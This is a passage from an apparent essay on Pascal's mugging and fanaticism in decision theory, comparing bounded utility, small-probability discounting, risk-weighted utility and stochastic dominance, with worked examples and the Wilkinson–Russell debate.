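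Such an agent may think that extra years become less valuable, or it may value them all equally but be extremely averse to risk. Beckstead and Thomas point out that not every theory of risk allows the second interpretation. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the agent replaces each probability p with a weight r(p), which can be much smaller than p. But the weight is still above zero, so a large enough prize makes up for the small weight unless utility has a ceiling.

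An intransitive agent could accept all the exchanges and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil could then sell the first ticket back for a small fee and start again, as in the money pump from the first section but with 50,000 more steps.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational, as they did for most of history. This may well describe how sensible people deal with muggers, but it provides no guarantee like the one above, which depends on the agent actually following a rule. Someone who sets the rule aside for huge values also has to decide which values are huge, and a mugger can make offers just below that level.

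### What a timid agent gives up

Turning down the devil's sixth exchange may not seem so bad, since 100,000 years is already a wonderful prize. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which the prize is unlikely to begin with. A raffle has a one in ten chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it usually saves 10,000 but malfunctions one time in a hundred and saves only 999. A second modification raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 modifications, the machine usually saves 10^1003 people and saves nobody if it malfunctions.

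Each modification multiplies the usual number of lives saved by ten, but adds a 1% chance of saving one fewer. Together, the modifications replace a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people with a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003. An agent timid enough to reject that exchange must reject at least one of the modifications, if its preferences are transitive.

Timidity also affects choices with ordinary probabilities. Suppose one gamble gives 10^10 years of happy life if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. A second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10^10 years is close enough to the upper bound, the agent chooses the first gamble to avoid the extra second of misery. One can reply that our intuitions about such long lives aren't reliable, and that the choice looks less strange if the numbers are 10^1000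 and 10^8000. That reply is easier to accept for one person's lifespan than for the number of people who get to live.

If utility depends on the total amount of good in the world, the value of helping someone depends on how much good already exists. Suppose the total utility of N good lives, anywhere and at any time, is N/(N + 10 billion). The first good life adds about 10^−10. After 990 billion good lives, the next one adds about 10^−14, so saving someone in our town is worth 10,000 times less if 990 billion people in distant galaxies have lived good lives.

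Beckstead and Thomas show how this can distort a choice. The inhabitants of a utopia have good records of a happy past, but their historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged them to hide a terrible history. To put numbers on the example, suppose there is a 99% chance that the records are true and 990 billion good lives came before, and a 1% chance that they are forged and the good and bad in the past cancel out. One policy will create a million good lives if the records are true, and another will create 20,000 if they are forged.

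| Policy | Chance that it works | Lives created | Utility per life | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works if the records are true | 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 10^−14 | about 10^−8 |
| Works if the records are forged | 0.01 | 20,000 | 10^−10 | 2 × 10^−8 |

Bounded utility ranks the second policy higher, even though that policy creates a fiftieth as many lives and is 99 times less likely to work. The bound was supposed to keep remote possibilities from dominating the agent's choices, but here it leads the agent to bet on a conspiracy theory.

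Some choices may reasonably depend on distant facts. Mennen, who defends bounded utility, gives an example in *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*. Alice and Bob are in danger and you can save only one of them. You then learn that someone has just copied Alice, and that the copy is on her way to a distant planet. Mennen thinks this is a reason to save Bob, because he would lose his only life and Alice would lose one of two. People also respect the wishes of dead relatives, who are just as far out of reach. But these examples involve copies of the same person, or people with wishes about what happens here. They don't explain why the happiness of strangers in another galaxy should make it less important to save Bob.

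A wider range makes all these problems rarer, because utility is then nearly proportional to value over a larger set of choices, but it also lets an adversary reverse larger advantages. With the function x/(x + K), the full range of utility is worth about K times as much as the first unit, so an adversary whose hypothesis has a small credence e can reverse an advantage of about eK such units. Once the agent has about 1,000K units, no prize can persuade it to take a 0.1% risk of losing everything.

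The compromise is easy for Bostrom's Pascal, who thinks only of his own happy days. If K is 10^15 days, a mugger whose promise has a credence of 10^−16 can reverse an advantage of only a tenth of a day, and Pascal won't refuse a 0.1% risk to what he has, however large the possible gain, until he has been promised nearly three quadrillion years. The compromise is much harder for an agent who wants to save lives and gives the mugger's promise a credence of one in a million. K can't be much more than a million lives if the possible loss is to be limited to one life. Once a billion people are safe, this agent won't accept a 0.1% risk to them to save any number of others.

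### Gambles that are better for everyone

Kosonen raises a further problem for combining bounded utility with total utilitarianism, the view that one population is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Total well-being has no obvious upper limit, so to keep utility bounded, the agent must convert the total into utility with a function that flattens out. Kosonen proves that this combination violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for some.

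Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people can either each have 10 units of well-being for certain or face a single coin toss that gives all of them 21 units or all of them nothing. If we judge each person's prospects by their expected well-being, the toss is better for everyone, because 10.5 is more than 10. Let the agent's utility for a total well-being of T be T/(T + 10,000). The certain option has a total of 10,000 and a utility of 0.5. The toss has a one in two chance of a total of 21,000, so its expected utility is about 0.34. The agent therefore chooses the certain option, even though the toss is better for every person.

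Someone could avoid this result by saying that each person should also be averse to risk, but Kosonen argues that other violations would still remain. The total also depends on how many people exist, so no attitude to risk within a single life can match the flattening of the total in every case.

The result is consistent with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If society and every individual follow expected utility theory, and society respects ex ante Pareto, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. An agent that flattens the total rejects this conclusion, so it must also reject one of the premises.

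For utilitarians, this counts heavily against bounded utility, because they often use ex ante Pareto to argue against egalitarians. It doesn't give them a reason to ignore small probabilities instead, since Kosonen shows that doing so violates the same principle. They could give up total utilitarianism, but that would mean changing their view of what is good to fix a problem about risk.

### The case from infinite gambles

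The strongest support for bounded utility comes from the axioms that justify using expected utility. Several theorems show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers gambles with finitely many outcomes and allows the function to be unbounded. Savage's theorem also covers gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and its utility function is always bounded.

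Kosonen explains the connection through the axiom of continuity. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Continuity requires that some gamble between A and C, with a small enough chance of A, is worse than B. If utility is unbounded, there is a prize worth at least 2 units, another worth at least 4, another worth at least 8, and so on. Let A be a gamble that gives the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds at least 1 to A's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. A one-in-a-googol chance of A, with nothing otherwise, also has infinite expected utility. The gamble is still better than B however small the chance of A is, so continuity fails.

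An agent that violates the axiom in this way can lose money. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and creates 2^n happy lives, where n is the number of tosses. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility has a ticket for an improved version that always creates one extra life. Once the agent knows the result, it will pay $100 to exchange it for a new ticket to the ordinary game, because any actual result is finite and the new ticket has infinite expected utility. But beforehand, the improved ticket is better than the ordinary one, so the agent will pay $50 to prevent the exchange and keep the ticket it already owns. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* counts bounded utility among the solutions to the St. Petersburg game, whether the prizes are money or utility.

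These problems don't depend on expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless ranking allows a similar gamble that is better than each of its possible outcomes, unless the ranking violates an even more basic principle. The principle is that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Reckless agents are also likely to become obsessed with infinity. They prefer a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize to any sure thing, so they must also prefer the same chance of an infinite prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia, and will continue as long as any doubt remains. A mugger can therefore exploit a reckless agent by promising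 an infinite payoff, without using Knuth's arrows to specify a huge finite one.

Mennen argues for bounded utility from the same difficulty. If someone values every life equally, however many there are, their expected utilities don't converge, as de Blanc's theorem would lead us to expect. Mennen concludes that such a person has no coherent preferences, and finds this more convincing than any abstract argument for valuing lives equally. Mennen would also accept an unbounded utility function if it grew slowly enough for expected utilities to converge in any situation the agent might actually face.

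Bounded utility also fits ordinary preferences when the probabilities aren't small. Suppose humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 happy people for certain, or take a 10% chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected population, but most people would think it crazy to take.

Mennen also considers giving each experience a share, or "measure", of a finite total, like Yudkowsky's "magical reality fluid". This would keep some of the appeal of valuing experiences equally. If an agent's own measure is about 10^−100 of the total, everything else together can't matter more than about 10^100 times as much as the agent does. To offer more, the mugger must also convince the agent that its measure is far smaller than it thought. But Mennen sees no strong reason to think such a measure exists. If it is just a preference, it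 seems arbitrary to care less about the same experience because of where it happens.

*Utility need not be bounded* disputes the argument from the axioms by revising Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility. The St. Petersburg game is then a kind of second-class gamble, like a function whose integral is infinite. The revised axioms exclude more troublesome games altogether, such as a version in which every other payout is a loss.

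This shows that bounded utility follows from a particular choice of axioms, not from the idea of rational choice alone. Supporters of unbounded utility can add that perhaps no finite amount of evidence could convince an agent that it has been offered a true St. Petersburg game. But de Blanc's agent has the problem before anyone offers it a game, so revising the axioms helps only if the agent's prior also makes its expected utilities converge.

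Since all the options have serious drawbacks, one could hold that rationality permits either attitude to long shots. An agent may then adopt a bound without having to show that everyone else should. Barrett is more confident in *In Defence of Moderation*, arguing that some of the arguments for fanaticism affect only the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the remaining difficulties too. A defender of bounded utility also has to answer Wilkinson's arguments that fanaticism is the lesser evil, which the next section discusses.

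### Doubt about one's own bound

Even an agent that accepts bounded utility may not be certain of it. Suppose Pascal is 99% confident that his utility has a range of 30,000 happy days, and gives a credence of 1% to the theory that every happy day counts equally, without limit. He weights the two theories by their credences, with an ordinary happy day worth one unit on both. His credence in the mugger is still 10^−16. The bounded theory now contributes less than 3 × 10^−12 units to the value of any promise, but for a promise of N days the unbounded theory contributes

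0.01 × 10^−16 × N = 10^−18 × N

This exceeds the value of the wallet when N is above 10^18, the number of days that Bostrom's mugger offered. Without the bounded theory, the mugger would have needed to promise 10^16 days, so Pascal's 99% confidence in a bound only multiplies the required promise by a hundred.

Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this result. They assume that the agent, and each theory it takes seriously, ranks gambles by expected utility. They also assume that if every theory ranks A at least as high as B, and some theory ranks it higher, the agent prefers A. This principle is like ex ante Pareto, with theories in place of people. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If one theory's utility function is unbounded, the agent's is too, except in unusual cases where theories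 cancel each other out.

A commenter on Mennen's post doubts that we can compare the units of a bounded theory with those of an unbounded one. If the commenter is right, the figure of 10^18 is arbitrary. But Beckstead and Thomas's argument doesn't depend on any particular way of converting between the units, because any weight above zero on the unbounded theory leaves the agent reckless. The mugger only needs Pascal to give that theory some credence, and a good philosophical argument that every life matters equally will achieve this. The mugger can then promise enough to make up for Pascal's low credence.

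Pascal could escape by following only the theory he finds most probable. But his choice would then depend on how he counts theories, as in MacAskill and colleagues' example of the divided theory. If he split his 99% credence evenly among more than 99 slightly different bounded theories, the unbounded one would become the most probable. Some philosophers deny that there are any rational requirements on how to act when unsure which values are correct. If they are right, Pascal is free to refuse but not rationally required to.

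He could also compress the unbounded theory's utilities into a finite range before averaging, which restores the eB/(1 − e) limit. But he may then reject a gamble that is better than the alternative under the unbounded theory and equally good under the bounded one, just as the flattened total led to a choice that was worse for all 1,000 people.

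## Ignoring or shrinking very small probabilities

A 1% doubt about bounded utility was enough to make the agent vulnerable to the mugger again. Other defences leave the agent's credences and utilities unchanged but reduce how much small probabilities count. If the agent treats a 10^−16 chance as zero, it doesn't matter how many happy days the mugger promises.

Supporters of these rules want to avoid fanaticism. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V for which a gamble that yields V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than v for certain. The 0 is only a point on a scale and can stand for a world already full of blissful lives. In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell (2023) adds a negative version, on which it is better to suffer any given finite loss for certain than to run a tiny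 risk of a large enough one. Someone who accepts both versions can be swayed by improbable promises and threats if the stakes are large enough.

In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Fanaticism implies that the research is better, even if its chance of success is one in 10^100 and the nets would save a billion people.

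### Treating a small chance as no chance

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton named this "Nicolausian discounting" in 2019. If the threshold is one in a million, Bostrom's Pascal treats it as certain that the mugger will break his promise, so he keeps his wallet.

Monton argues for ignoring very small probabilities on the grounds that we only live once. People often defend expected utility by pointing out that the average result of many independent gambles almost certainly ends up close to their expected value, but nobody lives long enough for a 10^−16 chance to come up. Kosonen notes that in her story of Satan's coin, where 20 million tosses have almost no chance of producing a single head, the long-run argument favours refusing. Wilkinson thinks Monton may be right about choices that affect only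 the agent's own life. But the fate of the world depends on countless agents, and if they all take gambles with tiny chances of success, some will eventually succeed. This reply assumes that the gambles are independent. Payments to a mugger are not, because they all fail if no Operators of the Seventh Dimension exist.

Nicholas Smith gave a different argument in 2014, that a decision rule has to tolerate small errors because nobody can calculate with unlimited precision. On this view, if an agent may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, it may also ignore outcomes with probabilities up to some small margin ε. Wilkinson replies that this rule, "ignore anything below ε", must also tolerate small errors, so the agent may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

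Smith's own rule may not stop the mugger. He calls the probabilities that an agent may ignore "rationally negligible", and Wilkinson says he prefers a reading on which the cutoff depends on the gamble. On that reading, if a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the cutoff is lower than the probability of the least likely one. An agent can still ignore the very unlikely outcomes of the St. Petersburg game, which has infinitely many outcomes. But the mugger's offer has only two, so the 10^−16 chance counts in full and Pascal pays.

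Razdan reads Smith's rule differently and recommends it for AI agents because it would block such offers. In Razdan's version, the cutoff can be no higher than the probability of the gamble's most likely outcome and no lower than the probability that the agent's reasoning has failed catastrophically. If the probability of such a failure is 10^−10, the agent ignores the mugger. Razdan argues that if a hypothesis starts below this lower limit, no evidence could raise it above the limit, because a fault in the agent would explain the evidence better.

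That is too strong, because an agent that watches 40 coin tosses should believe the sequence it sees, even though any particular sequence has a probability of about 10^−12. A fault could have produced any of a trillion sequences, so it is a poor explanation for this one. Razdan also suggests that a group of agents could safely consider smaller probabilities, since a majority is unlikely to fail at once. With three independent agents, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10^−20, and with a cutoff at that level the group would still consider the offer from Bostrom's mugger. A designer can choose a higher cutoff, but could not then justify it by the group's reliability.

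Intuition is also a poor guide to the right level. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was one in 100 or one in a million.

### Getting past the threshold

Bostrom's mugger has to raise Pascal's credence by a factor of ten billion to get past a threshold of one in a million, which takes about 33 bits of evidence. Pascal gives him nothing at a credence of 0.9 in a million, but at 1.1 in a million the mugger can take everything Pascal owns by promising enough. The threshold therefore gives real protection against a stranger who only talks, but much less against one who can stage a convincing display.

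The threshold also does little about the devil's tickets, each of which offers ten times as many years of life but a slightly lower chance of getting them. An agent with this threshold accepts about 13,800 exchanges and ends up having traded a guaranteed year of life for a one-in-a-million chance of a longer life.

An adversary can also change how the possibilities are described instead of changing the evidence. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) objects that ignoring unlikely states makes decisions depend on how someone describes the world. Suppose a house has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, and an adversary wants its owner to cancel the insurance. The adversary lists a fire in each of the year's 8,760 hours as a separate possibility. Each has a probability of about one in nine million, so the owner ignores them all.

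The mugger instead merges possibilities to get a larger probability. He asks Pascal to imagine ten billion different beings, each with a separate 10^−16 chance of rewarding a generous man. The chance that at least one of them does so is about one in a million, which reaches the threshold.

Razdan's limit on the cutoff creates another vulnerability. Suppose the mugger adds that, if he fails to deliver the happy days, he'll toss a coin 57 times and give Pascal a number of grains of sand that depends on the exact sequence. There are about 1.4 × 10^17 possible sequences. If Pascal believes this part, each failure outcome has a probability of about 7 × 10^−18, so the happy days, at 10^−16, become the most likely single outcome. The cutoff would then have to be no higher than 10^−16 and no lower than 10^−10, which is impossible.

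Barrington lists other problems with ignoring a state. The agent doesn't care how small a risk below the threshold is or how bad the outcome would be. It also won't bet on the state, whatever the odds. An adversary could exploit this by buying insurance from the agent for a penny. If the policy pays a billion dollars in an event with a probability of one in two million, the agent expects to gain a penny, but its own credences imply an expected loss of about $500.

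Small offers can also add up. Suppose an adversary pays the agent a penny to accept a one-in-ten-million risk of death, and the agent ignores the risk and takes the penny. Over ten million such offers, it collects at most $100,000 and has a 63% chance of dying. Replying to Smith in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Yoaav Isaacs argued that such a rule must permit any amount of risk unless it violates dominance reasoning. Wilkinson counts this among the compelling replies to such views. The agent could add up the risks before starting, but only if it knows how many offers are coming, and the risks it has already survived give it no reason to refuse the next offer.

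### Which small probabilities to ignore

Some gambles have only improbable outcomes. In a raffle with a billion tickets and a different prize for each, an agent that ignored every outcome with a probability below one in a million would have nothing left to evaluate. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that the agent therefore needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore, and that any precise procedure gives either fanatical verdicts or cyclic preferences.

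One such procedure is tail discounting, in which the agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a one-in-a-million share of the probability at each end. This handles the raffle because most of the prizes are in the middle. Splitting a fire into 8,760 versions also no longer makes the agent ignore it, because the versions stay next to each other in the order.

The promise made by Bostrom's mugger normally falls in the end of the distribution that Pascal ignores. But suppose Pascal already has a one-in-a-million chance of an even better reward, say 10^20 happy days in the next life, whether he pays or not. That reward fills the ignored end by itself, so the mugger's promise of 10^18 days now falls just inside the part that counts. At its full credence of 10^−16, the promise is worth 100 units, so Pascal hands over his wallet, giving up a sure good for a 10^−16 chance,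 which the threshold was supposed to prevent.

The agent could instead compare options two at a time and ignore any difference between them whose probability falls below a threshold. Suppose an adversary offers two boxes, each of which contains one unit of utility and adds a 0.6-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would lose a billion units. The agent ignores the risk each box adds, so it prefers one box to none and two boxes to one. But two boxes together add a risk of 1.2 in a million, which is above the threshold and amounts to an expected loss of 1,200 units. The agent therefore prefers no boxes to two, and will give up as much as 1,198 units to return them. The adversary can then restart the cycle by offering the first box again. Cibinel considers letting the threshold vary with the context, but argues that this brings back either the fanatical verdicts or the cycles.

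Kosonen compares several versions of discounting. Some ignore improbable outcomes, while others ignore improbable states of the world or the tails of a gamble's distribution of outcomes. She thinks that one way of exploiting agents who discount small probabilities, the Independence Money Pump, is a difficult challenge for defenders of discounting. It works because a chance that is above the discounting threshold by itself may fall below it when another uncertain event must also happen.

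Suppose the agent will receive one unit if a coin lands heads. An adversary announces that, if it does, it will offer to exchange the unit for a 1.5-in-a-million chance of ten million units. After heads, the agent would accept, because the chance is above the threshold and worth 15 units. But before the toss, the chance of winning the ten million is only 0.75 in a million, which is below the threshold and counts as zero. The agent therefore prefers its half chance of one unit, and pays the adversary a tenth of a unit not to make the offer. It could have kept that tenth and simply refused the exchange after heads. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it avoids this loss, but after heads it has to turn down an exchange that it then values at fifteen times what it holds.

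### Weighting by rank

Buchak's risk-weighted utility has no need of a threshold. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, its value is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function r rises from 0 to 1 and expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the agent follows ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives a half chance of the better outcome a weight of only a quarter. With more than two outcomes, the agent applies r to the chance of doing at least as well as each of them, so splitting an outcome into equally good versions doesn't change the gamble's value.

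The table shows how much weight such an agent gives the mugger's claims, at a credence of 10^−16. The wallet is worth one unit.

| Mugger's claim | Weight in expected utility | Weight if r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of 10^18 happy days | 100 | 10^−14 |
| Promise of 10^34 happy days | 10^18 | 100 |
| Threat to take away 10^18 happy days | 100 | about 200 |

The cautious agent turns down Bostrom's offer but accepts one that is 10^16 times as large. It also gives threats twice as much weight as an ordinary maximiser does, because the same caution that reduces the weight of a small chance of gain increases the weight of a small risk of loss. To reject every promise, however large, the agent needs r to be exactly zero for small probabilities, which Wilkinson notes is one way for the theory to avoid fanaticism. The agent then has a threshold again and, as with tail discounting, a mugger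 can get past it if a better outcome already takes up the probability that the agent ignores.

### Background uncertainty and stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney proposes a much weaker theory. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. On Tarsney's view, as Russell describes it, an agent should not choose a dominated option, and this is the only requirement decision theory imposes. If Pascal considers only his own happy days, neither of his options dominates, so he may choose either. Keeping the wallet guarantees him one happy day, and paying gives him his only chance of having 10^18.

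The answer can change if Pascal cares about all the happiness in the world and doesn't know how much there is. Suppose his uncertainty about the rest of it follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much fatter tails, and half of the probability lies within 10^16 days of the middle. Keeping the wallet makes the difference to whether the world reaches a given total only if everything else falls less than one day short of it. For a total in the middle of the distribution, the chance of this is about 3 × 10^−17. Paying makes the difference if everything else falls short by any likely amount and the mugger is honest, and the chance of that is about 5 × 10^−17. Paying is also more likely to make the difference for every other total, so it stochastically dominates refusing.

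Uncertainty on that scale is plausible. The hundred billion people who have ever lived had roughly 10^15 days of life in total, and nobody knows how many other planets are inhabited. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney thinks rational people are uncertain enough about distant planets to justify gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and probably gambles with much smaller chances. So the theory allows Pascal to refuse if he is selfish, but may require him to pay if he is impartial.

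Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because even where dominance does not rank the options, taking the gamble is no worse than refusing it. This gives someone facing a mugger little protection, since they are permitted to refuse but not required to.

Fat tails also cause trouble for anyone who relies on expected values, because some fat-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy distribution, have no expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for the value of humanity's future. If so, impartial and risk-neutral views that rely only on expected value imply that no real option is ever better than any other.

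### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's defence does not rely on expected utility theory. He assumes that the value of a world is the total value of the lives in it, that "better than" is transitive, and that a stochastically dominant option is better. He then argues from further principles:

- Minimal Trade-Offs: a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for some fixed, small proportional reduction in its probability.
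- Scale Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it still is after we multiply all the values in both by the same positive number.
- Background Independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it still is after we add the same fixed value to every outcome of both.

The principle of Minimal Trade-Offs leads to fanaticism by small steps, as the devil's exchanges do. Wilkinson concedes that an opponent of fanaticism can deny this principle without obvious trouble. Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold denies it at that threshold.

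Scale Independence is harder to give up, at least for someone who thinks that each extra life adds the same value. But anyone who accepts it and rejects fanaticism must also accept that, at some points, a minute change in probability matters more than any difference in the prize. For example, if the threshold is one in a million, a 1.000001-in-a-million chance of one happy second is better than a 0.999999-in-a-million chance of 10^(10^10) happy lives. Bounded utility avoids this result by violating Scale Independence.

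The Egyptology objection was first an argument against judging a population by its average well-being, which would make the value of having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson turns it against opponents of fanaticism. If they reject Background Independence, the right choice can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, and if they accept it, the choice can still depend on how uncertain they are about Egypt. They think that for some sure good and some tiny chance, no prize would make the gamble better than the sure good. But if the same uncertainty about Egypt is added to both options, and its tails are fat enough, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure good, as it did for Pascal.

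Wilkinson then moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have more left to discover. Suppose years of research would reveal exactly how much value its history contained. Background Independence implies that, whatever the research found, the opponent of fanaticism would then judge the gamble no better than the sure good. But before the research, stochastic dominance requires the same person to judge the gamble better. Wilkinson considers it deeply irrational to hold a view that you know you would abandon whatever you learned. An adversary could profit by selling such a person the gamble, then a history of the Indus Valley, and then the original sure good at a higher price.

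### Russell's reply

Russell shows that this Indology objection applies to fanatics too. A fanatic must accept that some gambles, like the St. Petersburg game, are better than any of their possible results. If X and Y are two independent gambles of this kind and Y's prizes are slightly larger, then Y stochastically dominates X and so is better. But once the fanatic learns Y's prize, Y is no better than the unresolved X. So the fanatic also holds a view that they would abandon on learning Y's prize, whatever it was.

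Wilkinson's Indology argument relies on the principle that Y isn't better than X if, for some question, Y wouldn't be better than X whichever answer we learned. Russell calls this Negative Reflection and proves that, with stochastic dominance, it implies that fanaticism is false. The argument's premises therefore can't all be true.

Russell has a similar result about the idea behind the Egyptology objection. The idea is that adding the same distant events to both options should never change which is better, even if we are unsure what those events are. Let W be the St. Petersburg game, which creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. We also toss a coin. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. X and Y each have the same probabilities as W with one life removed from every outcome, so W is better than either. But X and Y together always create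 exactly twice as many lives as W. For example, when W creates 8, one of them creates 1 and the other creates 15. If adding the same distant events never changed which option is better, W here and W in another galaxy would be better than X here and Y there, even though the total number of lives is certain to be the same.

Although the strongest principles count against fanaticism, weaker ones support it. The Sure Thing Principle, combined with Background Independence and a few technical assumptions, implies that either fanaticism or its negative version is true. Nicolausian discounting avoids this conclusion by violating the Sure Thing Principle. If two options differ only in what happens given an event whose probability is below the threshold, the agent treats them as equal, even if one is certain to be better when the event happens.

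Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks that all the consistent views are very strange. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies that the premises of the Egyptology argument can withstand these objections. Bottomley and Williamson continued the debate in January 2025 with *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, published in *Ethics*, the journal that published Wilkinson's original defence. In a 2026 proposal for AI agents, Razdan opposes fanaticism on the practical ground that an agent anyone can redirect with a promise is unsafe, whatever the axioms imply.

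### The mugger in the pub

In Balfour's story, which contains no magic, a mugger meets Pascal's descendant in a pub and says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. According to the mugger, the brewery that makes the descendant's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish one in time, so the descendant can save humanity by buying the mugger a pint.

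Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and, if it is real, gives the rest of the story one in a million. Research suggests that 10^16 people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. The pint therefore saves

10^−9 × 10^−6 × 10^16 = 10 lives

in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early anyway and cuts the figure by a factor of 100. That leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days, which is still a good return on £2.

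He would keep his money if he applied a threshold of 10^−10 to the whole story, which has a credence of 10^−15. But the threshold might not protect him if he worked in stages. He could first assume the plague is real and work out what the pint is worth. It has a one in a million chance of helping, so it is worth 10^10 lives. He could then multiply by his credence in the plague, 10^−9. Both probabilities are above the threshold, so he would ignore neither and would pay.

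The mugger's parting warning is that Pascal will face the same problem everywhere, even when nobody is lying to him. If he drives to one shop, he passes a diplomatic building and might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might make some future leader more impulsive. The mugger gives the usual answer that such possibilities won't cancel exactly, so an expected utility maximiser has to choose a grocer by its effect on human survival. A threshold is a clear improvement here, because Pascal can ignore both possibilities and go to the shop he likes.

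But it would also make him ignore serious proposals. Russell cites Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the value of humanity's future, on which cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^24 is better than saving 100,000 lives. A project that did only that would have a far smaller chance of making a difference than the pint (10^−15) or the wallet (10^−16), so any threshold low enough to admit the project would also admit both muggers.

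Many worthwhile efforts also consist of individually negligible contributions. If ten million people each have an independent 10^−8 chance of preventing a catastrophe, each person's chance falls below a threshold of one in a million, but their combined chance is almost 10%. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine the case for prioritizing the far future. Her thesis considers whether people should look at what they can achieve together rather than alone.

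Counting by groups separates some muggers from some real long shots. If Balfour's mugger tells the same story to ten million drinkers, the chance that any of them saves humanity is still only 10^−15, because the story is true for all of them or for none. Their chances don't add up as the independent contributors' do. But the positronium research, which nobody is lying about, has the same all-or-nothing structure, since the universe either allows such computers or doesn't. If the chance that it does is below the threshold, a group of any size would dismiss the research along with the mugger.
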